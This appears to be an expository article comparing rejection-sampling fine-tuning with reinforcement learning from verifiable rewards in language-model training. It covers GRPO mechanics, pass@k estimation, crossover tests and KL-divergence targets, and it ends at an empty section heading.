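# Output diversity and pass@k after fine-tuning on verified samples and after on-policy reinforcement learning

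## The two training methods and how coverage is measured

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. An answer is sampled by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The starting text, called the prompt, is usually a mathematics or programming problem here. Because each token is drawn at random, two runs on the same prompt seldom give the same answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Temperature 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the likelier tokens more strongly. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token.

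For some problems, a program called a verifier can check answers automatically, returning 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. It might compare a final number with the known one, or run a proof through a proof assistant such as Lean. During training, the model attempts many problems, the verifier scores the attempts, and a training procedure uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) discards the incorrect answers and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) treats the score as a reward and adjusts the model to increase it, usually with a method named PPO or GRPO. Both methods tend to make a single attempt more likely to succeed, but they can also narrow the range of solutions that turn up over many attempts. It is an open question whether RFT keeps more of the original model's solutions than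 PPO and GRPO do.

The base model is the model before the training under study. Many papers reserve the term for a model that has only been pretrained on raw text. Here the term also covers a model already fine-tuned on human solutions, if the training under study starts from that model.

Verifiers make mistakes. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available model with about four billion parameters, on counting puzzles whose answer is a single integer. An early version of the checker required an exactly formatted answer line, and out of 49,600 answers it marked 3,326 correct ones as wrong. Chaudhry loosened the rule before training. Wrongly accepted solutions are harder to remove, because a checker that checks only the final number will pass a solution that reaches the right number by luck through faulty reasoning.

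### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Chaudhry's experiment shows the procedure in a plain form. The base model answers each of 100 training prompts 192 times at temperature 1, which makes 19,200 answers. The verifier marks them all. A script then drops the incorrect ones, along with exact duplicates among the correct ones; on a prompt set of mixed difficulty that left 7,961 answers. The last step is ordinary fine-tuning, which lowers the loss

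L = − Σ log π(y | x)

summed over the kept answers, where x is a prompt, y a kept answer and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives that answer, the product of its token probabilities. In effect each training step raises the probability of the tokens in a kept answer, given the tokens before them. Training went over the data four times on this prompt set. Nothing in the loss refers to the answers that the verifier rejected.

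The kept answers are spread very unevenly across the prompts. With 192 samples per prompt, a problem that the base model solves 90% of the time yields about 170 training examples, while one it solves 1% of the time yields about two. In Chaudhry's mixed set, the 34 hard prompts out of 100 supplied only 595 of the 7,961 examples, and five prompts supplied none.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and their version differs from Chaudhry's in ways that matter for diversity. They sampled from a model already fine-tuned on human solutions to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and then trained the pretrained model on both the human solutions and the new ones. They also removed more duplicates, keeping one answer for each distinct list of equations (3+4=7 and 4+3=7 count as different).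 A derivation that the model produced forty times therefore appears once in the training data, so the data is spread more evenly across derivations than the model's own samples are. Dropping only exact copies, as Chaudhry did, probably changes much less, because long answers rarely repeat word for word. Yuan and colleagues got similar accuracy when they left the duplicates in.

The method described so far is single-round RFT, in which all the samples are drawn from the base model before fine-tuning starts. In iterated RFT, the fine-tuned model attempts the prompts again, the verifier marks the new answers, and another fine-tuning run follows. This usually continues for a handful of rounds; Chaudhry ran three, with 64 samples per prompt in each. Per-step RFT draws new samples for every batch. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sampling four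 answers to each of 1,024 prompts at a time and fine-tuning the current model on the correct ones before sampling again. The name "per-step" is slightly loose, since an implementation may take several gradient steps on one batch of samples before drawing the next.

All of these descend from expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) developed for the board game Hex. A slow tree search (the expert) finds strong moves, a fast neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this loop to language models, replacing the expert with a check on the final answer. A problem the model never solves adds no training data, so the loop eventually stops reaching new problems, a limit that every later version shares. To address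 this, *STaR* gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that leads to it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tried hints in preliminary experiments but got many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, so its method, ReST-EM, relies on repeated sampling alone.

Two further methods began outside mathematics. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for matching human preferences, and *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced one for machine translation. Both methods scored answers on a graded scale with a learned reward model. When a verifier scores each answer 0 or 1 instead, keeping the best answer means keeping a correct one.

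| Method | Source | New samples | Answers kept | Fine-tuning starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Zelikman and colleagues | every round | the greedy answer, if correct | the original model |
| RAFT | Dong and colleagues | every batch of prompts | the best of K | the current model |
| RFT | Yuan and colleagues | once | one per list of equations | the pretrained model |
| ReST | Gulcehre and colleagues | every "Grow" step | those above a rising threshold | the previous model |
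| ReST-EM | Singh and colleagues | every round | correct ones, at most ten per problem | the base model |

A method can sample from the newest model without continuing to train that model. Singh and colleagues went back to the base model's weights in each round to limit drift. Compared with continuing from the previous round's weights, this gave similar results on the task they trained for and much better results on other tasks.

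### One update of GRPO, and how PPO differs

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, works on small groups of answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model viewed as a distribution over answers. One update in Chaudhry's runs went as follows.

1. The model, with its current weights, gives eight answers to each of eight prompts.
2. The verifier marks each of the 64 answers 0 or 1, and the mark is the reward.
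3. Within each group of eight, every answer receives an advantage: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. One gradient step changes the weights. It raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
5. The 64 answers go in the bin, and the updated model produces the next 64.

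Chaudhry repeated this 300 times. Because the samples always come from the model as it currently is, the training is on-policy.

GRPO uses the group mean from the third step as the baseline for judging each answer. It reinforces a correct answer much more strongly when correct answers are rare in the group than when they are common. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If seven are correct, each of them gets about +0.38 and the one incorrect answer gets about −2.65.

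When all eight answers have the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. This happens on problems the model always fails or always solves. In Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty runs, such groups made up 26–29% of all groups in the first 25 steps and 61–70% in the last 25. RFT also gets no training data from a prompt with eight failures, but it would train on all eight answers from a prompt with eight successes.

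PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method, usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. Much of GRPO's appeal is that it avoids the memory and computation a critic requires. With a critic, however, the model can still learn from a prompt whose answers all receive the same reward. If the critic predicts 0.9 and the answer is correct, an advantage of roughly 0.1 remains. Both methods clip the update so that moving a token's probability far from its value at the time of sampling brings no further gain.

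Many descriptions of RLVR include a second term that holds the model near its starting point. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, write the reward with this term as

R(y, x) = v(y, x) − β log [π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

where v is the verifier's mark and β sets the strength of what is known as the KL penalty. An answer that has become far likelier than it was under the base model loses some of its reward. But Kruszewski and colleagues also point out that some groups set β to zero, and Chaudhry did so as well. The expected reward is then simply the chance of a correct answer, and it does not depend on how the model divides its probability among the correct ones. A model that repeats one correct solution forever scores as well as a model that spreads itself over twenty.

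RFT and RLVR are closely related. Zelikman and colleagues observed that if the reward is 0 or 1, only correct answers contribute to the gradient of the expected reward, because the terms for incorrect answers are multiplied by zero. Discarding failures and imitating successes therefore approximates a policy gradient, most closely when the samples come from the current model. In this sense, per-step RFT is a simple reinforcement-learning method that has no baseline and does not directly lower the probability of incorrect answers.

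### Pass@k

Pass@k is the usual way to check whether a model has lost solutions that it used to find occasionally, which accuracy on one attempt cannot show. It is the probability that at least one of k independent samples solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so experimenters draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

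pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer, and if fewer than k samples are incorrect it is zero. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. Putting c/n in place of p in the earlier formula is tempting but gives values that are too low on average. With one correct answer in 64 samples and k = 8, the estimator gives 0.125 and the shortcut about 0.118. When k equals n the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so a pass@64 from 64 samples is simply a count of the problems that the model solved at least once, and rather a noisy one on a small test set.

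Pass@1 depends on the sampling temperature and is not the same as greedy accuracy. On Chaudhry's 300 test problems, the base model answered 67.3% correctly with greedy decoding, but only 42.5% of its samples at temperature 1 were correct. An improvement in one measure does not establish an improvement in the other.

An example with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose the base model solves each problem with probability 0.1. Its pass@1 is 0.10, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9^64, or about 0.999. Training then raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0. Pass@1 rises to 0.45, the average of 0.9 and 0, but pass@64 falls to 0.5 because the trained model never solves the second problem. The trained model is still ahead with six attempts, 0.50 to 0.47, but the base model leads from seven attempts on.

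If the second probability had fallen to 0.02 instead of 0, the trained model's pass@64 would be about 0.86 and its pass@1000 would be nearly 1. So a lower pass@64 may mean that solutions are gone or only that they have become rarer, and the only way to tell which is to measure at a larger k.

### Coverage, solution diversity and policy entropy

Papers on this subject often use the word "diversity" without specifying which kind. Coverage is the share of problems in a set that the model solves at least once within a large stated number of samples. Pass@k at large k measures coverage, but k varies (64 for Chaudhry, 256 for Kruszewski and colleagues), and figures at different k are not directly comparable. Solution diversity is how many different correct solutions the model produces for a single problem, and how evenly it produces them. Policy entropy is the average uncertainty of the next-token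 distribution, computed at each position as −Σ q log q, where q runs over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is near zero when the model almost always writes the same thing.

A model that has memorised exactly one solution to every problem has full coverage but almost no solution diversity. Yuan and colleagues found a milder version of this on the GSM8K training questions. Out of 100 samples per question, a model with 33 billion parameters gave an average of 88.7 correct solutions, but only 2.78 distinct ones, counted by their equations. A model with 7 billion parameters gave 53.3 correct and 5.25 distinct. This compares two different models rather than one model before and after training. Raising the larger model's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 narrowed the gap, but the larger model was still more accurate and less varied than the smaller one (82.4 correct, 4.77 distinct).

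Coverage can also fall while solution diversity stays the same. In the two-problem example, the trained model may still solve the first problem by five different routes, used as evenly as before, but it can no longer solve the second. A diversity score computed only over solved problems would not reflect that loss.

Entropy is the least precise guide of the three, because it also counts uncertainty about wrong answers and about wording. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely answers that differ at one token, two correct and two incorrect. Removing the incorrect ones cuts the entropy at that token from two bits to one without losing a correct solution. A model can also keep its entropy high by phrasing a single argument in many ways, even if it has only one method. Xiong and colleagues report that entropy falls rapidly under per-step RFT, and they reasonably connect this with reduced exploration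 and with GRPO's eventual lead. However, the accuracy they tabulate is the average over 16 samples per problem, which estimates pass@1, so the drop in entropy does not by itself establish a loss of coverage.

The main question about RFT and RLVR is therefore whether RFT leaves the model with higher coverage, measured by pass@k at large k, than PPO or GRPO when they start from the same base model and reach a similar pass@1. A difference in the final scores would not reveal its cause, because the methods differ in several ways. Chaudhry's GRPO runs refreshed their samples 300 times, while single-round RFT sampled once. They also used incorrect answers as well as correct ones, compared answers within groups, and trained on each sample once, while RFT made several passes. Any of these differences could affect which of the base model's solutions the trained model still produces.

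## What released reinforcement-learning models show at large k

A simple way to look for solutions lost in training is to sample a released RLVR model and its base model many times on the same problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for mathematics, programming and problems posed with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had enough attempts. This result started a dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. Later work has confirmed the pattern for some models and failed to find it in others.

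### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly tested checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that ran GRPO on pretrained models with correctness as the only reward. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had strong results on AIME, a hard American school competition. They sampled answers of up to 16,384 tokens at temperature 0.6, drawing up to 128 samples per problem on larger benchmarks such as MATH500 and up to 1,024 on AIME24, which has only 30 problems.

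The pass@k curves look much the same on every benchmark. The trained model starts higher, but the base model's curve climbs more steeply and overtakes it at a crossover somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest Qwen base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On AIME24, the trained models led by nearly 30 points at small k but still fell behind eventually.

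Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones, a view researchers call sharpening. One piece of evidence is which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

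A base model could also reach the right number by luck, given hundreds of tries, so Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems. On GSM8K questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, with one ambiguous case left out, and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses do occur, but they do not seem to favour the base model much.

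Less evidence supports the claim that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model. Part of that evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but this was checked on only two problems, with 16 answers to each.

Lower entropy explains only part of the gap in pass@k between the trained model and the base model. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

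Released checkpoints differ in training data and recipe, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with each of six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). At large k, these models lost less ground to the base model than the released models did, and some lost none. On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 changed little, from 69.1% for the base model to between 67.0% (DAPO) and 69.7% (Reinforce++) for the trained ones. On MATH500, all six finished slightly above the base model at k = 256.

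The GRPO figures in that comparison come from a run of 150 steps, and Yue and colleagues found a larger loss of coverage when they trained for longer. Pass@256 on the held-out problems fell from 68.3% at step 150 to 66.6% at step 300 and 63.9% at step 450, while pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 28.3%. The first 150 steps had raised pass@1 by about 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. Any comparison of RFT with RLVR has to account for training length, because a heavily trained GRPO model would look worse than a lightly trained RFT model even if the two methods were equally good at keeping solutions.

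Neither of two remedies raised pass@k at large k to the base model's level. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised it slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty, which should hold the model near its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

### Testing a whole curve at once

Two curves that cross on a plot may cross by chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, set out to find which of the crossings would survive a proper test. Let

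D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

with both measured on the same problems. A crossover is then the claim that D is positive at some k and negative at some larger k.

Testing each k separately does not establish this. The estimates of pass@100 and pass@101 come from the same sampled answers, so they are nearly identical. If a few lucky successes for the base model push D(100) below zero, they push D(101) and D(102) below zero too, and one chance result looks like several independent confirmations. Checking a hundred values of k with ordinary error bars also gives a hundred chances of a false alarm. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which is far too strict when the tests are nearly identical. In a simulation Yang built to resemble one of the real comparisons, the corrected tests detected a real loss 11% of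 the time, and Yang's own test detected it about 22% of the time.

Yang's test treats each problem's whole difference curve as a single observation. It works as follows.

1. For every problem, compute the difference in estimated pass@k at every k, and average over problems to get the observed D(k).
2. Draw one random number per problem from a standard normal distribution, and multiply that problem's entire deviation from the average curve by it.
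3. Average the results over problems, and record the largest deviation from zero anywhere along the curve, measured in standard errors.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times. The deviation that 95% of the repetitions stay under sets the width of a band around the observed curve.

The simulation uses a single random number per problem for all k, so neighbouring points move together as they do in the data. The band should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang certifies a crossover only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

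Yang applied the test to nine public checkpoints, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH-500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, another RLVR model. Token limits ranged from about 3,000 to 16,000. Six of the nine curves crossed visibly, but only the crossover for the SimpleRL-Zoo model built on Qwen2.5-7B passed the test, and it passed narrowly. The top of its band did not drop below zero until k = 114, and then by less than 0.001. No crossover passed after a correction for testing several models.

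The audit does not refute Yue and colleagues, because it had little chance of detecting losses this small. For ProRL, another of the nine, Yang estimated that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples each would have a 14% chance of certifying the crossover if it was real. An 80% chance of detecting just the loss at large k would take about 8,000 problems. The SimpleRL-Zoo models trained from the three larger Qwen bases were all behind their bases at k = 128, by 1.7 to 2.5 points, but these results are not independent because the models answered the same problems. The audit also did not include Minerva, where Yue and colleagues saw their nine-point gap. It does establish that a visible crossover on a few hundred problems is weak evidence when the gap is a point or two.

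Extra computation is also better used on more problems than on more samples per problem. For one of the comparisons, Yang calculated that about a million answers would detect the loss 88% of the time under a strict threshold if spread over 4,000 problems, compared with 49% if spread over 1,000.

### How the token limit changes the result

Evaluations cap the length of an answer and count it as incorrect if it reaches the cap before stating a result. Base models often write longer and less disciplined answers than their RLVR versions, so a tight cap lowers their scores more. Yang showed this by comparing DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model already fine-tuned on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Changing the cap led to three different conclusions about the two models on the same 1,000 problems.

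| Token limit | Base answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | D at k = 1 | D at the largest k | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | no crossing |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible crossing, not certified |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | certified crossover |

More than half of DeepScaleR's apparent gain at k = 1 under the 8,000-token limit disappeared when the base model had enough tokens to finish its answers. The longer limit also revealed a loss at large k. A short limit can also make a reinforcement-learning model look worse relative to its base. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL ran out of tokens more often than their base model and scored below it at every k up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, neither showed a supported loss.

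The 8,000-token limit probably explains little of the results for the larger SimpleRL-Zoo models. The three Qwen base models with at least 7 billion parameters and their trained versions all reached it on less than 2% of their answers. The limit matters far more for the smallest model, whose base version failed to finish 78% of its answers. The trained version stayed well ahead at every k, but a good part of that lead may come from having learned to end its answers within the limit.

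### A cleaner test, with mixed results

Half of the audit's problems came from DeepScaleR's own training data, which made them a poor test of that model. Yang therefore assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with that data, fixed the analysis in advance, and gave four RLVR models and their base models 128 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. With 128 attempts per problem, D(128) is the difference between the number of problems that only the trained model solved and the number that only the base model solved, divided by 1,060. Yang reports the problems that only the base model solved, and the number that only the trained model solved can be calculated.

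| RLVR model | pass@1, base → trained | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the RLVR model | D(128) | Crossover certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% → 68% | 33 | 12 | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% → 72% | 33 | 11 | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74% → 80% | 14 | 22 | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% → 78% | 22 | 21 | −0.1 points | no |

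The crossover meets this standard for the two smaller models, and their base model first takes the lead somewhere between roughly 10 and 60 samples. That base model still hit the token limit more often than the two trained models did, so its measured coverage is, if anything, too low. The evidence does not show that either larger model loses to its base model, so the crossover is not a universal effect of RLVR.

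The four models differ in training data and recipe as well as size, so this comparison cannot show which of these explains the difference. AceReason's lead is statistically significant only up to k = 33. The test stopped at 128 samples, so it would miss a crossover at larger k.

### Problems locked onto one wrong answer

The losses are confined to a small set of problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed on 33 problems, 3.1% of the total, that their base model had solved at least once. Yang calls such problems locked and puts their share at roughly 2% to 3% across all the comparisons in which the pass@k curves cross.

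Yang reports that removing the locked problems, which only the base model solved, eliminates every crossover. At the largest k this result is guaranteed, because the trained model cannot be behind once those problems are removed. Some problems are also locked by chance. The base model solved 27 of the 1,060 problems exactly once in 128 attempts, and 16 of these were among DeepScaleR's 33 locked problems. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all 128 attempts about 37% of the time, so a problem can become locked without any change in the model's ability.

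The trained models' answers to these problems are better evidence. More than 99% end normally with a clearly marked result, and Yang found no correct answer that the verifier had missed. The models repeat the same wrong answers. In the clean test, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of all attempts at a locked problem, compared with 32% at other problems of similar difficulty. In about half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. On one olympiad problem, the trained model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, although the correct answer is 179/250. Some of its reasoning reached the step that leads to the correct value, then questioned that step and returned to the wrong value.

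How often the base model solves a problem does not by itself predict whether the model will stop solving it after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang split ProRL's attempts into two halves and found the same contrast in each, so sampling luck does not explain the difference between these two problems.

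Some of the missing solutions have only become rarer, but others may be gone for practical purposes. ProRL had 22 locked problems in the earlier 16k evaluation. A larger k recovered nine of them, but the other 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts at each. Yang then gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution, written by the base model, for nine of the unsolved problems. ProRL never succeeded with up to 128 tokens of the solution. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts with 2,048 tokens and in 17.2% with 4,096 tokens, which is close to the whole solution.

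DeepScaleR had never trained on the problems in the clean test, so it must have lost the ability to solve them by training on other problems, which strengthened habits that happened to be wrong for these. The loss is hard to notice during training because scores on the training problems are rising.

### Problems that become solvable

Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that RLVR makes some new problems solvable, but then loses a larger number of others by training too long on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes over the data), with eight attempts per problem in each epoch.

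Suqin Yuan and colleagues start from how quickly pass@256 saturates. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is 1 − (7/8)^256, or about 10^−15 below 1. More training on the problem cannot noticeably raise that figure, but it can still concentrate the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often. Yuan and colleagues call such updates overtraining, and by their count most updates in a standard run are of this kind.

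This argument is slightly overstated, because one success in eight attempts may be luck. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem will occasionally solve it once in eight attempts, but its pass@256 on that problem is only about 72%. The argument holds for problems that the model solves several times out of eight.

The timing of the losses fits this account. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues found the same late decline in their long GRPO run.

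Suqin Yuan and colleagues looked for gains by taking the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retesting them after each epoch. Some became solvable, mostly early in training. But the trained model also kept losing the ability to solve problems that the base model had solved, and these losses eventually outnumbered the gains.

But a base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is one in a thousand, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in a fresh batch of 256, without any training. Some of the newly solved problems must be due to chance, so Suqin Yuan and colleagues include an analysis of sampling noise.

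Their second experiment is less affected by this difficulty because it changes the training and compares overall pass@256. They restricted the updates to problems with a fixed number of successes in the eight attempts (none, one, four or eight). Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, with larger drops as the number of successes rose.

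RFT and standard GRPO both skip a group with no correct answers. Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained on such groups by giving each incorrect answer a reward of −1, without comparing answers within the group, so these updates only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. The improvement in coverage therefore came from updates that neither method normally makes.

Bayesian Boundary Gating turns this idea into a training method by weighting each problem by how much its pass@k could still improve. In the reported settings, only problems with at most three successes in eight attempts contribute. The method also gives correct answers less weight than incorrect ones. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so compared with the base model, the method solved three more and GRPO solved two fewer.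 On the other three benchmarks, the method scored 0 to 0.4 points above the base model at k = 256. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 was slightly lower than GRPO's, at 75.6% against 77.5%.

These results are stronger evidence that training can preserve coverage than that it can add much. They come from one training set and one model, and by Yang's standard, benchmarks of this size cannot show whether differences as small as those at k = 256 are real.

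Another reply is that RLVR needs to run for longer. According to Yang, ProRL argues that prolonged training across diverse domains expands what a model can solve. The long GRPO runs are some evidence against this, because coverage kept falling, but they used a single set of mathematics problems, and ProRL's argument depends on training across varied domains as well as for longer.

On competition mathematics, Yang's clean test gives little support to the claim that ProRL expanded coverage. ProRL solved 11 problems that its base model had missed, but missed 33 that its base model had solved. The results are consistent with a weaker claim, that ProRL's longer training does not seem to have reduced coverage further. ProRL gained more at k = 1 than DeepScaleR did from the same base model (11.4 points against 7.6) and lost about the same amount at k = 128. However, the two models differ in more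 than training length, and a test of competition problems cannot show whether ProRL expanded coverage in other domains.

### The missing comparison with RFT

None of these released models has an RFT counterpart trained from the same base model on the same problems. The checkpoints can therefore show that coverage sometimes falls after RLVR, but not whether an RFT model would still solve the problems that the RLVR model no longer solves.

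The overtraining argument, if correct, gives some reason to expect that RFT would lose them too, because most of its training examples come from problems the base model already solves often.

Yue and colleagues included one model trained by imitation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and it scored higher than its base model at every k they measured. But it was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, whereas RFT uses the base model's own solutions. The distilled model's advantage could come entirely from its teacher. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the solutions' source, both methods have to start from the same base model and train it on its own answers. Yang's own GRPO and supervised fine-tuning runs share a base model, but the fine-tuning used reference solutions, so they meet only the first condition.

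## The filtered base model as a common target

The direct comparison between RFT and RLVR is missing, but there is a mathematical argument that RFT should preserve more diversity. Both methods push the model towards the same distribution, the base model with its incorrect answers removed, but they measure the distance to it in opposite directions. As a correct solution disappears from the model's output, RFT's measure grows without limit, while RLVR's barely changes. Kruszewski and colleagues use this difference to explain why RLVR models lose diversity. The formulas are correct, but they don't show on their own that RFT preserves more, because a model that reaches the target keeps all the base model's diversity among correct answers, whichever method trained it.

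### The target

Imagine sampling the base model on a prompt x indefinitely and discarding every incorrect answer. The remaining answers follow the distribution

p(y | x) = π_base(y | x) v(y, x) / Z(x)

where v is the verifier's mark, 0 or 1, and Z(x) is the total probability of a correct answer, which is the base model's success rate on x. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one again. A problem with Z(x) = 0 has no target.

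Suppose the base model gives three correct solutions to a prompt, with probabilities 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and gives wrong answers with total probability 0.60. Then Z = 0.40, and the target gives the three solutions probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The first solution is still 15 times as likely as the third.

Many other distributions also contain only correct answers. This one is the closest to the base model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

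KL(q || r) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / r(y)]

which is zero when q and r are the same and positive otherwise. (Logarithms here are natural.) For any q that contains only correct answers, KL(q || π_base) = KL(q || p) − log Z. The last term does not depend on q, so the best choice is q = p.

A model that matched the target would solve every problem the base model can solve on the first attempt. It would also give the rare third solution to the example prompt more often. The chance of getting that solution at least once in 64 attempts is 73% for the base model and 96% for the target model. Matching the target therefore cannot reduce coverage. If a trained model no longer solves a problem that its base model could solve, it does not match the target on that problem.

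### RFT minimises the forward KL

In single-round RFT, every sample comes from the base model and the verifier removes the incorrect ones, so the kept answers are draws from p. With enough of them, the average fine-tuning loss on a prompt approaches −Σ p(y | x) log π(y | x), where π is the model in training. The forward KL, which measures from target to model, is

KL(p || π) = Σ p log p − Σ p log π

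The first sum does not depend on the model's weights, and the second is the fine-tuning loss, so lowering the loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

This derivation assumes an unlimited supply of kept answers, but a real run has a finite pool. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on a fixed dataset as minimising the forward KL to the frequencies in that dataset, which may differ from those in p. In the example, 192 samples miss the third solution about 2% of the time, but eight samples miss it 85% of the time. If the pool lacks a solution, the loss doesn't train the model to keep producing it. Kruszewski and colleagues add that RFT can overfit a finite pool.

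Removing duplicates also changes the target. Yuan and colleagues keep one answer per list of equations, so if the three solutions use different equations and all appear in the pool, each makes up a third of the data.

### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL

With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, RLVR maximises

J(π) = E[v(y, x)] − β KL(π || π_base)

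where the expectation is over answers from the current model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this amounts to matching a target. Define

p_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(v(y, x)/β) / Z_β(x)

where Z_β(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential multiplies each correct answer by e^(1/β) and leaves each wrong answer as it was. Expanding KL(π || p_β) and rearranging gives

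J(π) = β log Z_β − β KL(π || p_β)

The first term does not depend on the model, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL, the divergence from model to target. A weaker penalty brings p_β closer to the filtered target, as the example prompt shows.

| Distribution | First solution | Second | Third | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.600 |
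| p_β, β = 1 | 0.483 | 0.129 | 0.032 | 0.356 |
| p_β, β = 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.166 | 0.042 | 0.169 |
| p_β, β = 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.00007 |
| Filtered target | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0 |

On this prompt, a penalty of β = 0.1 already gives almost exactly the filtered target, although Kruszewski and colleagues call it strong. The penalty matters more on very hard problems. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the target at β = 0.1 still produces wrong answers about 98% of the time.

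### The cost of losing a solution

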